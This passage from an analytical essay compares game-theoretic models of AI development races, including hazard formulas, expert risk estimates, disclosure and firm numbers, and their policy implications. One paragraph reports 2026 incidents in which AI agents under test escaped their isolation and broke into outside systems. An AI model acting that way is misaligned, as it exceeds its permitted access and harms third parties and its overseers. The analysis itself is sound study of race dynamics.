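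A small change to the baseline game shows why learning could matter. Suppose the developers don't know whether a fast winner causes a catastrophe 20% or 60% of the time, and think the two equally likely. The average risk is 40%, so going fast against a careful rival earns 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48, more than the 45 from being careful, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Then a serious but survivable accident happens, of a kind that is three times as likely if the true risk is 60% as if it is 20%. The developers now think there is a 75% chance that the risk is 60%, which raises the average to 50%. Going fast against a careful rival then earns only 40, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

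A period without accidents would make the developers bolder. If one developer concealed an accident, only that developer would learn from it, and the two would then have different estimates of the danger. A model with a fixed, known risk cannot show how a near miss might change the race.

### The offers of September 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, starts from these remarks.

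When Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI reported this in September 2026 in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

A one-shot model can't represent this exchange, in which one company made a commitment, another saw it and responded, and either can still go back on its word if the other does. A modeller could add a round of talks before the single choice, which might help players in a stag hunt reach the better equilibrium. But the companies would still choose simultaneously and only once, so neither could watch whether its rival keeps a promise and then adjust its own pace.

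The offers don't prove that the companies are in a repeated game in which restraint can last. Companies give up little by voicing public support, so they would have reason to do so even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, or if they hoped to hold off newer rivals.

OpenAI offered to match access for evaluators, but this did not commit either company to developing AI more slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, access of this kind can make pacing possible in the middle region, but racing remains an equilibrium there. If the companies distrust each other as much as the firms in the middle row of the table do, more transparency may not help. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms, so they leave open how other American companies and their Chinese competitors would respond to even a lasting bargain between Anthropic and OpenAI.

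## Catastrophe risk as a known function of safety effort

Most AI race models include a formula that gives the chance of catastrophe for any set of developers' choices, and they assume every developer knows it. In the baseline game, the chance is 10% if the winner is careful and 30% if it is fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, both firms know the hazard rate at every level of technology, so they agree about the danger even if they distrust each other.

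### Ways of writing down the risk

In the racing-to-the-precipice model (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level. A winner that raises s from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the risk from 40% to 30%, and one with s = 1 runs no risk. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. The enmity e runs from 0, for teams that don't mind who wins, to 1, for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Emery-Xu and colleagues later started from the same risk formula.

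In *To regulate or not*, as in the laboratory race, the chance of a setback depends only on how often a developer skipped precautions, so skipping them at the start is as risky as skipping them just before the finish.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models safety as harder to achieve as AI becomes more powerful. Developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and a parameter θ measures how much each gain in performance undermines safety. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles the computing power for both, that chance falls to 86% when θ is 2 and rises to 91% when θ is 0.5.

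Two more recent models use hazard rates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with changing speeds, the hazard may jump when the leading firm passes the safety threshold, and each further step above it adds no more danger than the one before. The economist Li Gan uses a more detailed formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026):

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>

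State hazard is the danger of using AI of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research cuts both hazards to 36% of what they would have been.

| Model | What determines the risk | Who can cause a disaster | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's safety level | The winner | All teams |
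| *To regulate or not* | Share of steps without precautions | Any unsafe developer | That developer, in the main version |
| Jensen and colleagues | Safety spending and performance | Every developer, or only the winner | All developers |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Leader's distance above a safety threshold | The leader | Both firms |
| Gan | Capability, pace and safety knowledge | Any lab | All labs |

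Each formula represents precaution as a single quantity, and risk always falls as that quantity rises. Small changes in precaution have small effects, apart from Fudenberg and Koh's possible jump. Jensen and colleagues let developers disagree about how much safety their spending buys, but each developer knows exactly what the others believe. In reality nobody knows the formula, and as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

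### The shape of the curve

A small example shows how much can depend on the formula. Two developers each divide a budget of 1 between speed, x, and safety, 1 − x. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe is Qx<sup>k</sup>, where Q is the risk at full speed. The risk is proportional to speed if k is 1, but if k is 4 it stays low until the developer is close to full speed. The loser gets nothing, and if there is a catastrophe, everyone gets nothing.

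If a developer's rival has speed y, its expected payoff is the prize multiplied by

x / (x + y) × (1 − Qx<sup>k</sup>).

Suppose the two are level and one raises its speed by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by about half a percent, from 50% to 50.25%. Call the current risk R. The extra speed raises R by k percent of itself, which lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by kR / (1 − R) percent. In equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance:

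1/2 = kR / (1 − R), which gives R = 1 / (1 + 2k).

The equilibrium risk doesn't depend on Q as long as the developers are below full speed. If k is 2 and a breakthrough in safety research halves Q from 0.5 to 0.25, each developer raises its speed from 0.63 to 0.89 and the risk stays at 20%. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same pattern, in which everyone learns how to make AI safer but the systems companies deploy a few years later are just as risky as before. The developers reach full speed when Q falls to 1 / (1 + 2k), and any further fall in Q lowers the risk.

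The value of k, by contrast, matters a great deal. The table uses Q = 0.5.

| k | Each developer's speed | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if a rule holds both to a speed of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 11% | 3% |

An observer who could see both budgets would find nearly the same behaviour in all three cases, although the risk in the top row is three times that in the bottom one. Knowing that full speed carries a 50% risk wouldn't help tell the cases apart, since that is true in every row. A speed limit of 0.5 lowers the risk by about eight percentage points whatever k is, so the case for having a limit is fairly secure. It is much less clear whether the limit is strict enough, because the remaining risk is 25% if k is 1 and about 3% if k is 4.

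The example also assumes that the developers agree about the danger. Suppose that k is 1 and one developer correctly believes that Q is 50%, while its rival believes it is 25%. The rival puts its whole budget into speed. The first developer responds by increasing its speed from 0.67 to 0.73, and the risk rises from 33% to 44%.

### Who can cause the disaster

In the example, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, but a lab that is behind could also lose control of a dangerous system. Suppose that either developer's system can fail, independently, and that one failure ruins both. Each developer still chooses the same speed, because its rival's risk reduces its payoff by the same proportion whatever speed it chooses. The total risk nevertheless rises from 33% to 56% when k is 1, and from 11% to 21% when k is 4.

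Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. They attribute this to a public-good effect, in which each state benefits from the other's precautions and so has less reason to take its own. The forum post *Information in risky technology races* concludes that, if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should focus more on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

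Failures can also have a common cause, since developers use similar training methods and hardware and hire each other's staff. Suppose one flaw would affect both systems, so that the overall risk is that of the riskier system. A developer that slows down alone then gains no safety, much like a country facing an accelerating rival in RAND's model. Any speed shared by both developers, from the one in the table up to full speed, becomes an equilibrium, and the risk could be anywhere from 1 / (1 + 2k) to 50%.

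Tests at two AI companies failed in similar ways in 2026. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, although the test environment should have isolated them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Because the incidents happened at competing companies within months of each other, one company's carelessness is unlikely to explain them fully. Both companies were testing models with advanced hacking skills and relying on barriers that didn't hold. Competition may also have led both to hurry, which is the only one of these shared causes that race models include.

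A shared cause of failure can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how many things have to go wrong. If one failure is enough, two systems that fail together are less dangerous than two that fail separately, because there are fewer chances for a catastrophe. But if a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 10% chance, the risk is 0.1% when they fail independently and 10% when the same flaw defeats all three. A formula that gives each developer one safety number can't distinguish these cases.

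### What a single quantity leaves out

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are normal in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Small faults combine in unforeseen ways, and extra safety devices can create new ways to fail. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. If AI systems are like this, more safety effort won't always reduce the risk, and nobody can specify in advance how risk depends on effort.

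Other scholars have pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex systems with few serious accidents. But these organisations repeat the same operations thousands of times and learn from small mistakes, while AI developers would be building something for the first time.

Combining different kinds of safety work also hides how a developer divides its effort. Alignment work aims to make an AI pursue its developers' intended goals, while security work aims to stop outsiders from stealing or misusing it. Suppose that ignoring either one completely carries a 50% risk, and that each risk is proportional to the square of the shortfall from full effort, as in the k = 2 example. A lab that gives both half of full effort has a 12.5% risk from each and a combined risk of 23%. A lab that gives full effort to alignment and none to security has a 50% risk, although its average effort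 is the same. Poor security can also affect who wins the race, because a rival that steals a model catches up.

In the example, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, slowing down and being careful are the same decision. Gan's labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so they can do one without the other. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers this to 54%. A shared limit on capability research lowers it to 4%, mostly by lengthening the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. These figures follow from invented inputs, so they don't show how well either policy would work in reality. But they explain why Gan thinks the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. The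 accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

Slowing down can raise the risk if the danger comes from existing systems. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which concerns technology in general, first assumes that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. If each new experiment instead carries a risk that doesn't depend on how many happen at once, speed doesn't change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case where acceleration is harmful because protection improves with time, independently of technology.

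A model that leaves out safety learning could make a pause look harmful when it would help. Suppose that AI carries a hazard of 1% a month for 12 months and then 10% a month for three months, after which the danger is over. The total risk is 34%. Extending the milder stage to 24 months raises it to 42%, because people live with the danger for longer. But if safety knowledge grows throughout at the rate in Gan's scenario, the same extension lowers the total risk from 16% to 13%, because the more dangerous stage begins with an extra year of knowledge.

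Race models also tend to limit how bad a catastrophe can be. In the example, as in the baseline game, a catastrophe leaves a developer no worse off than losing the race. The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change in 2009, argued that when people know little about extreme outcomes, they should assign them a probability that falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse (a fat tail). The worst cases can then dominate the expected loss. For instance, if a disaster ten times as bad is one-fifth as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result depends on strong assumptions about the probabilities and how people value enormous losses.

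The limit on losses is reasonable in a model that predicts what a company will do, since the company can lose only what it has. A government that used the same model to decide whether a policy is worth its cost would leave out most of the possible harm.

### When a single quantity is enough

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements a modeller could add, but say that the simple model is enough to give useful insights. This is a good defence if the aim is to learn whether a change makes a race more or less dangerous. The table shows the equilibrium risk in the example when Q is 0.5, first with no changes and then with one change at a time.

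| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, loser gets nothing | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Five developers, losers get nothing | 44% | 29% | 17% |
| Two developers, loser gets half the prize | 20% | 11% | 6% |

Whatever the value of k, extra competitors raise the risk and sharing the prize lowers it, so a modeller can reach both conclusions without knowing the shape of the curve. Competition also raises risk in models with other formulas. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both speed and danger. In their model, a catastrophe harms every firm, whoever caused it (UChicago Harris, 2026). Gan also finds that total risk rises with the number of labs in the cases calculated, even though each lab may devote less of its computing power to capability research.

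The sizes of the effects are far less reliable. When k is 1, giving the loser half the prize reduces the risk to 20%, the same as the risk without sharing when k is 2. Misjudging the shape of the curve can therefore change the estimated risk as much as sharing the prize does.

Even the direction of a model's prediction is reliable only if more safety effort reduces the risk, which Perrow's theory puts in doubt, and if the change being studied affects all kinds of safety work alike. The second condition resembles the economist John Hicks's result that several goods can be treated as one if their prices always rise and fall in proportion. A bigger prize for winning meets this condition because a developer gives up more for every hour it spends on alignment, security or testing instead of speed. A fine for leaking AI models rewards only security, and a developer might improve its security by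 cutting its alignment research. In a formal model with one safety number, this would appear as an improvement even if the total risk had risen.

What developers know can also determine whether adding teams makes a race safer or more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always increases the danger when nobody knows any team's capability. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough relative to risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

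## Inputs that cannot be measured

A modeller who knew exactly how risk depends on safety effort would still need numbers to put into the formula. Company accounts and public tests supply a few. For others there are only opinions, and rivals keep some of the most important numbers secret.

Outsiders can measure spending and, roughly, the gap in capability. Roussel and colleagues mention a roadmap to superintelligence from the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But a race model needs the split between spending on safety and spending on speed, which this total doesn't show. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, but nobody knows how to convert that into Roussel and colleagues' capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and national income into one number without a unit.

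No data exist on the probability of catastrophe or the value of being first, because no AI has caused such a catastrophe and nobody has yet reached AGI. Modellers rely on opinion for these inputs.

Rivals also have reason to hide their beliefs and their progress. A lab that is ahead may conceal its progress to avoid spurring its competitors, and one that is behind may exaggerate its progress to keep its investors. Statements of fear are also hard to trust, because even a developer determined to race benefits if they make its rival more careful. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as an objective quantity that both states know, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

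### Two thresholds in the baseline game

In the baseline game, a fast winner causes a catastrophe with probability r = 30%, but the best choice changes as r varies. Against a careful rival, going fast earns 80(1 − r) and being careful earns 45, so being careful is better once r passes about 44%. Against a fast rival, going fast earns 50(1 − r) and being careful earns 18, so being careful is better once r passes 64%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is below 44% and a stag hunt when r is between 44% and 64%. When r is above 64%, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

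The second input to vary is how bad a catastrophe is. The baseline game treats it as no worse than losing. Suppose instead that it costs each developer an extra L. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, 30% if both are fast, and 26% if one is fast and the other careful, because the fast one wins 80% of the time. The payoffs become:

- Both careful: 45 − 0.1L each.
- Both fast: 35 − 0.3L each.
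- One fast, one careful: 56 − 0.26L for the fast developer and 18 − 0.26L for the careful one.

The game becomes a stag hunt when L exceeds about 69, and being careful is always best when L exceeds 425. The second threshold is much higher because a developer that slows down alone reduces the risk only from 30% to 26% and gives up most of its chance of winning.

### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer in the December 2024 survey was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

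Some people who have worked at the leading labs give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

The table uses these estimates as the risk from a fast winner in the baseline game. Like the original figures, it assumes that the risk from a careful winner is a third as large. The last two columns give L as a multiple of the prize.

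| Risk if the winner is fast | Whose estimate | L that ends the prisoner's dilemma | L that makes Careful always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median researcher, 2023 | 10 | 42 |
| 10% | Median researcher, 2024 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 18% | Mean of researchers, 2024 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | Irving | 0 | 1.25 |
| 70% | Williams | 0 | 0 |

If a catastrophe is three times as bad as the prize is good, the estimates lead to three different games. The median researcher's figure gives a prisoner's dilemma, the mean gives a stag hunt, and Irving's makes caution the best choice in every case. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Irving's argument that the companies could stop on their own and that they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination.

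None of these estimates matches the input the model requires. Irving gave no date in the statement cited, Williams gave three years, and the survey covers all future AI advances. More importantly, a race model needs one risk for a careful developer and another for a fast one. The difference between them is how much a developer reduces the risk by slowing down, and a single overall estimate does not include it.

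The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the baseline game uses those two risks, the loss from a catastrophe has to be about 3.6 times the prize to end the dilemma. But rapid progress isn't the same as carelessness, so the forecasts still only roughly match the risks in the game.

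Risk estimates also depend on how the outcome is defined and how the question is worded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and they put the probability above 10% within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of researchers who gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the wording.

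Critics object to the whole exercise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in that survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the survey over-represents researchers who worry about existential risk. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

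Khlaaf's objection is stronger against a figure for extinction, which nobody could check afterwards, than against forecasts of smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and that forecast can be checked by then. Still, a forecaster who was right about events of that size could be badly wrong about human extinction. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little was known to give any figure (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

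### Two models that depend on these inputs

Roussel and colleagues build their model from four variables: the capability gap, the winner's advantage (W), the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence (C), and technological uncertainty (σ). W runs from 0 if coming second is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. C is measured against a safe win worth 1. In the model, a pause carries no risk of catastrophe, while a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk.

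These values determine which of four "worlds" the two states end up in. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races.

The 15% is presented as empirically grounded. The evidence is a median estimate of around 5% for extinction, a survey result that 38–51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, and an older survey that gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. No calculation connects these figures to 15%. The 38–51% is a share of researchers rather than a probability, and the 31% includes outcomes well short of catastrophe. The 15% is a reasonable guess from the literature, but other guesses would be as reasonable.

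The table uses their formulas for two evenly matched states. It starts from their sample values (W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk) and changes one at a time.

| | C at which a joint pause is stable | C at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Risk of 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk of 30% | 0.6 | 21 |

Doubling σ cuts the second threshold by three quarters, which is a lot for an input that nobody can estimate. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ controls how much luck affects which of the two states wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the states always wins. Evidence that superintelligence might be impossible therefore wouldn't tell a modeller which value to use.

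The last two rows imply that a higher risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a lone pause harder. In this model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so a state that pauses while its rival races gives up more of its chance of winning.

The capability gap matters just as much. When C is 3 and the other inputs keep their original values, two equally capable states are in Trust, so diplomacy could get them to a joint pause. If one state has a lead of 0.2 in the model's units, enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, they are in Subversion, and the laggard races while the leader pauses. To use the model, an adviser has to know whether the American lead is nearer 0 or 0.2.

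The forum post cited earlier for the structure of "if we don't build it, they will" uses a simpler model. Two sides each choose to build superintelligence or pause, and if both pause, both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to win. With probability p its AI is misaligned and both sides suffer a loss D; otherwise the builder gains W. Building alone has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is above W / (W + D). Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt, and a joint pause is an equilibrium.

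If doom is as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that builds alone can't lose. The post's writer considers nine a conservative figure and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own estimates a deal with China should be possible.

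This argument moves most of the uncertainty into the ratio of D to W. A commenter pointed out that for a person in power, winning could mean living more or less forever, which would make W enormous. The writer replied that government leaders mostly don't think about this, though the heads of AI labs might. If so, the companies and the governments could be playing different games.

### Why racing doesn't reveal the game

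Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. But seeing developers race would not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in a stag hunt may race too.

Suppose the risk from a fast winner in the baseline game is 50%, which makes the game a stag hunt. A developer that puts the chance of its rival going fast at q expects a payoff of 45 − 27q from being careful and 40 − 15q from going fast, so it goes fast if q is above about 42%. Two developers who distrust each other that much will both race, just as they would at a risk of 30%, where racing is best whatever q is. An observer who sees them race therefore can't tell whether they think the danger is low or expect each other to go fast. The speed-up of the American and Chinese programmes that Tan cites could also come from two states that would gladly stop if they trusted each other.

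A change in behaviour is more informative. If one developer slows down and the other follows, they are probably not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but they could be in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Even a perfect inference would show only what the developers believe about the danger, not its actual size, which a regulator needs to know.

### Rankings instead of numbers

Modellers can reply that they don't need exact numbers, because the order of the payoffs determines which game the developers are playing. In the RAND model with the earlier sample values, an official who sets c at 5 and one who sets it at 20 disagree about the danger but agree that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

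This works when the estimates all fall on one side of a threshold. It helps less with AI because the cells of a race model's payoff table contain gambles. Almost everyone would rank a safe win above a safe loss, and a safe loss above a catastrophe. But to rank racing alone against joint restraint, a modeller has to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher chance of catastrophe, which requires the same probabilities and values that nobody can measure.

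In the baseline game, a player prefers joint restraint to racing alone when the risk from a fast winner exceeds 44%, and prefers being left behind to a mutual race when it exceeds 64%. Experts' estimates of that risk fall on both sides of each threshold. Giving the loser a larger share can reverse the same two rankings.

The assumption that both sides would rather pause together than race together can also fail. In the forum post's model, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is half as bad as winning is good. If both sides build and each is equally likely to win, each expects more than it would get from a joint pause when the risk of doom, p, is below about 2.7%. At 2%, neither side wants an agreement, so there is no dilemma. If one side instead has a 70% chance of winning, it prefers the race up to a risk of about 6%, while its rival prefers a joint pause at any risk.

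## Policy conclusions that reverse between models

Even perfect measurements would not settle what a government should do, because models with different structures can support opposite policies. A government could make AI developers disclose how capable their systems are, limit the number of developers or their computing power, enforce safety rules, or sign a treaty. Each of these policies reduces danger in some models and does harm in others, and sometimes the same policy can do either within a single model.

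### Telling rivals where they stand

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, where the winner's safety level alone sets the risk, disclosure can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and μ, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. How much safety n teams with enmity e choose in equilibrium depends on what they know:

- **No information.** No team knows even its own capability, and all of them choose μ / (en), up to 1, as before.
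- **Private information.** A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x / (en − e + 1), up to 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble.
- **Public information.** Only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake only by making its AI less safe than the leader's by more than Δ. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to 1. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

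The table applies their formulas to two teams. A higher μ means that capability matters more and cutting safety matters less.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this state, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies now test their own models constantly, so a government's realistic choice is between private and public information. Disclosure helps in the second row and hurts in the last two. With private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, whereas with public information,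 the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close. As μ rises, the first condition becomes unlikely faster than the second.

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept this structure for two states but let luck affect who wins. A state whose score is d ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

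In this version, publishing capabilities can lead the states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or to cut corners if they learn that they are close. Suppose e is 1 and m is 4. If the states learn that they are level, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If they learn that one leads by a full point, which is as much as a state can gain by abandoning safety altogether, the leader takes every precaution. The risk is then about 15%, all of it from the chance that the laggard wins.

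When the decisiveness parameter m is large, the danger from close races dominates, and public information can be riskier than private information. When m is small, public information is safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch occurs at about m = 6. Their earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information holds only when races are highly decisive. Ignorance is at least as safe as private information in every case.

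Emery-Xu and colleagues say that m is hard to quantify, but suggest that it is high when states can forecast their progress well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so rising enmity could also explain the haste.

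Their other cases suggest that openness can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, an error the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. More openness might have slowed that buildup. In contrast, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were behind, and they hurried to catch up. These cases illustrate how information changes the pace of a race, whereas the model is about skipping precautions.

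Openness can slow the race in Gan's model, where every lab publishes its research findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research raises the danger of every lab's systems. Labs that care about their own survival therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that are exactly level and know it take no precautions at all. The results differ because these teams can still win by cutting safety, while labs in Gan's model immediately share any progress with their rivals. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave out some research and help foreign competitors.

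### More competitors, or richer ones

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few companies, a government that limits each company's computing power can make the race more dangerous. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical value.

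A small example with invented figures has the same feature. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of total speed. The probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI with modest resources, and one year with large resources.

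| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe, modest resources | Risk of catastrophe, large resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

With two firms and modest resources, each has a 50% chance of winning and faces a 24% risk of catastrophe. The arrival of AGI is worth 0.5 × 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.14 to each firm, which gives both a reason to hurry. If both get more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so impatience matters less and they can spend a larger share on safety. With ten firms, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.71 − 0.29 = −0.22, so each firm would like to delay AGI and has a reason to go slowly. If all ten get more resources, each firm's rivals will bring AGI soon whatever it does, so going slowly delays AGI less and each firm shifts towards speed. With three firms, the value is exactly zero and more resources do not change the share spent on safety.

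The ten firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, explained in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

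A cap on computing power could still be worthwhile with two firms. The table gives the risk once AGI arrives, and the cap also delays its arrival. If safety knowledge grows with time, as in Gan's model, the delay could reduce the risk by more than the firms' lower safety spending raises it.

The models agree more about the number of competitors, since extra ones usually raise the risk. The exception is Armstrong and colleagues' model with private information, where extra teams can lower the risk, but only to a limited extent. By their formulas, when e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if μ is 2, and lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if μ is 5. The effect changes direction at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk is already only 5%.

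The effect of an extra competitor also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

### Regulating a race to a near or distant goal

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues find that the case for safety rules depends on how close the goal is. As in the earlier evolutionary example, developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and those that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback. Developers also earn money from intermediate products each round. An inspector may catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing that round.

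When the goal is near, the prize outweighs everything developers earn along the way. They then end up unsafe, to their own detriment, when the chance of a setback, p, is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. With s at 1.5, this is the 33% to 78% range from the earlier example. Within this range, a rule that pushes developers towards safety helps. Below 33%, such a rule slows down development that benefits all of them.

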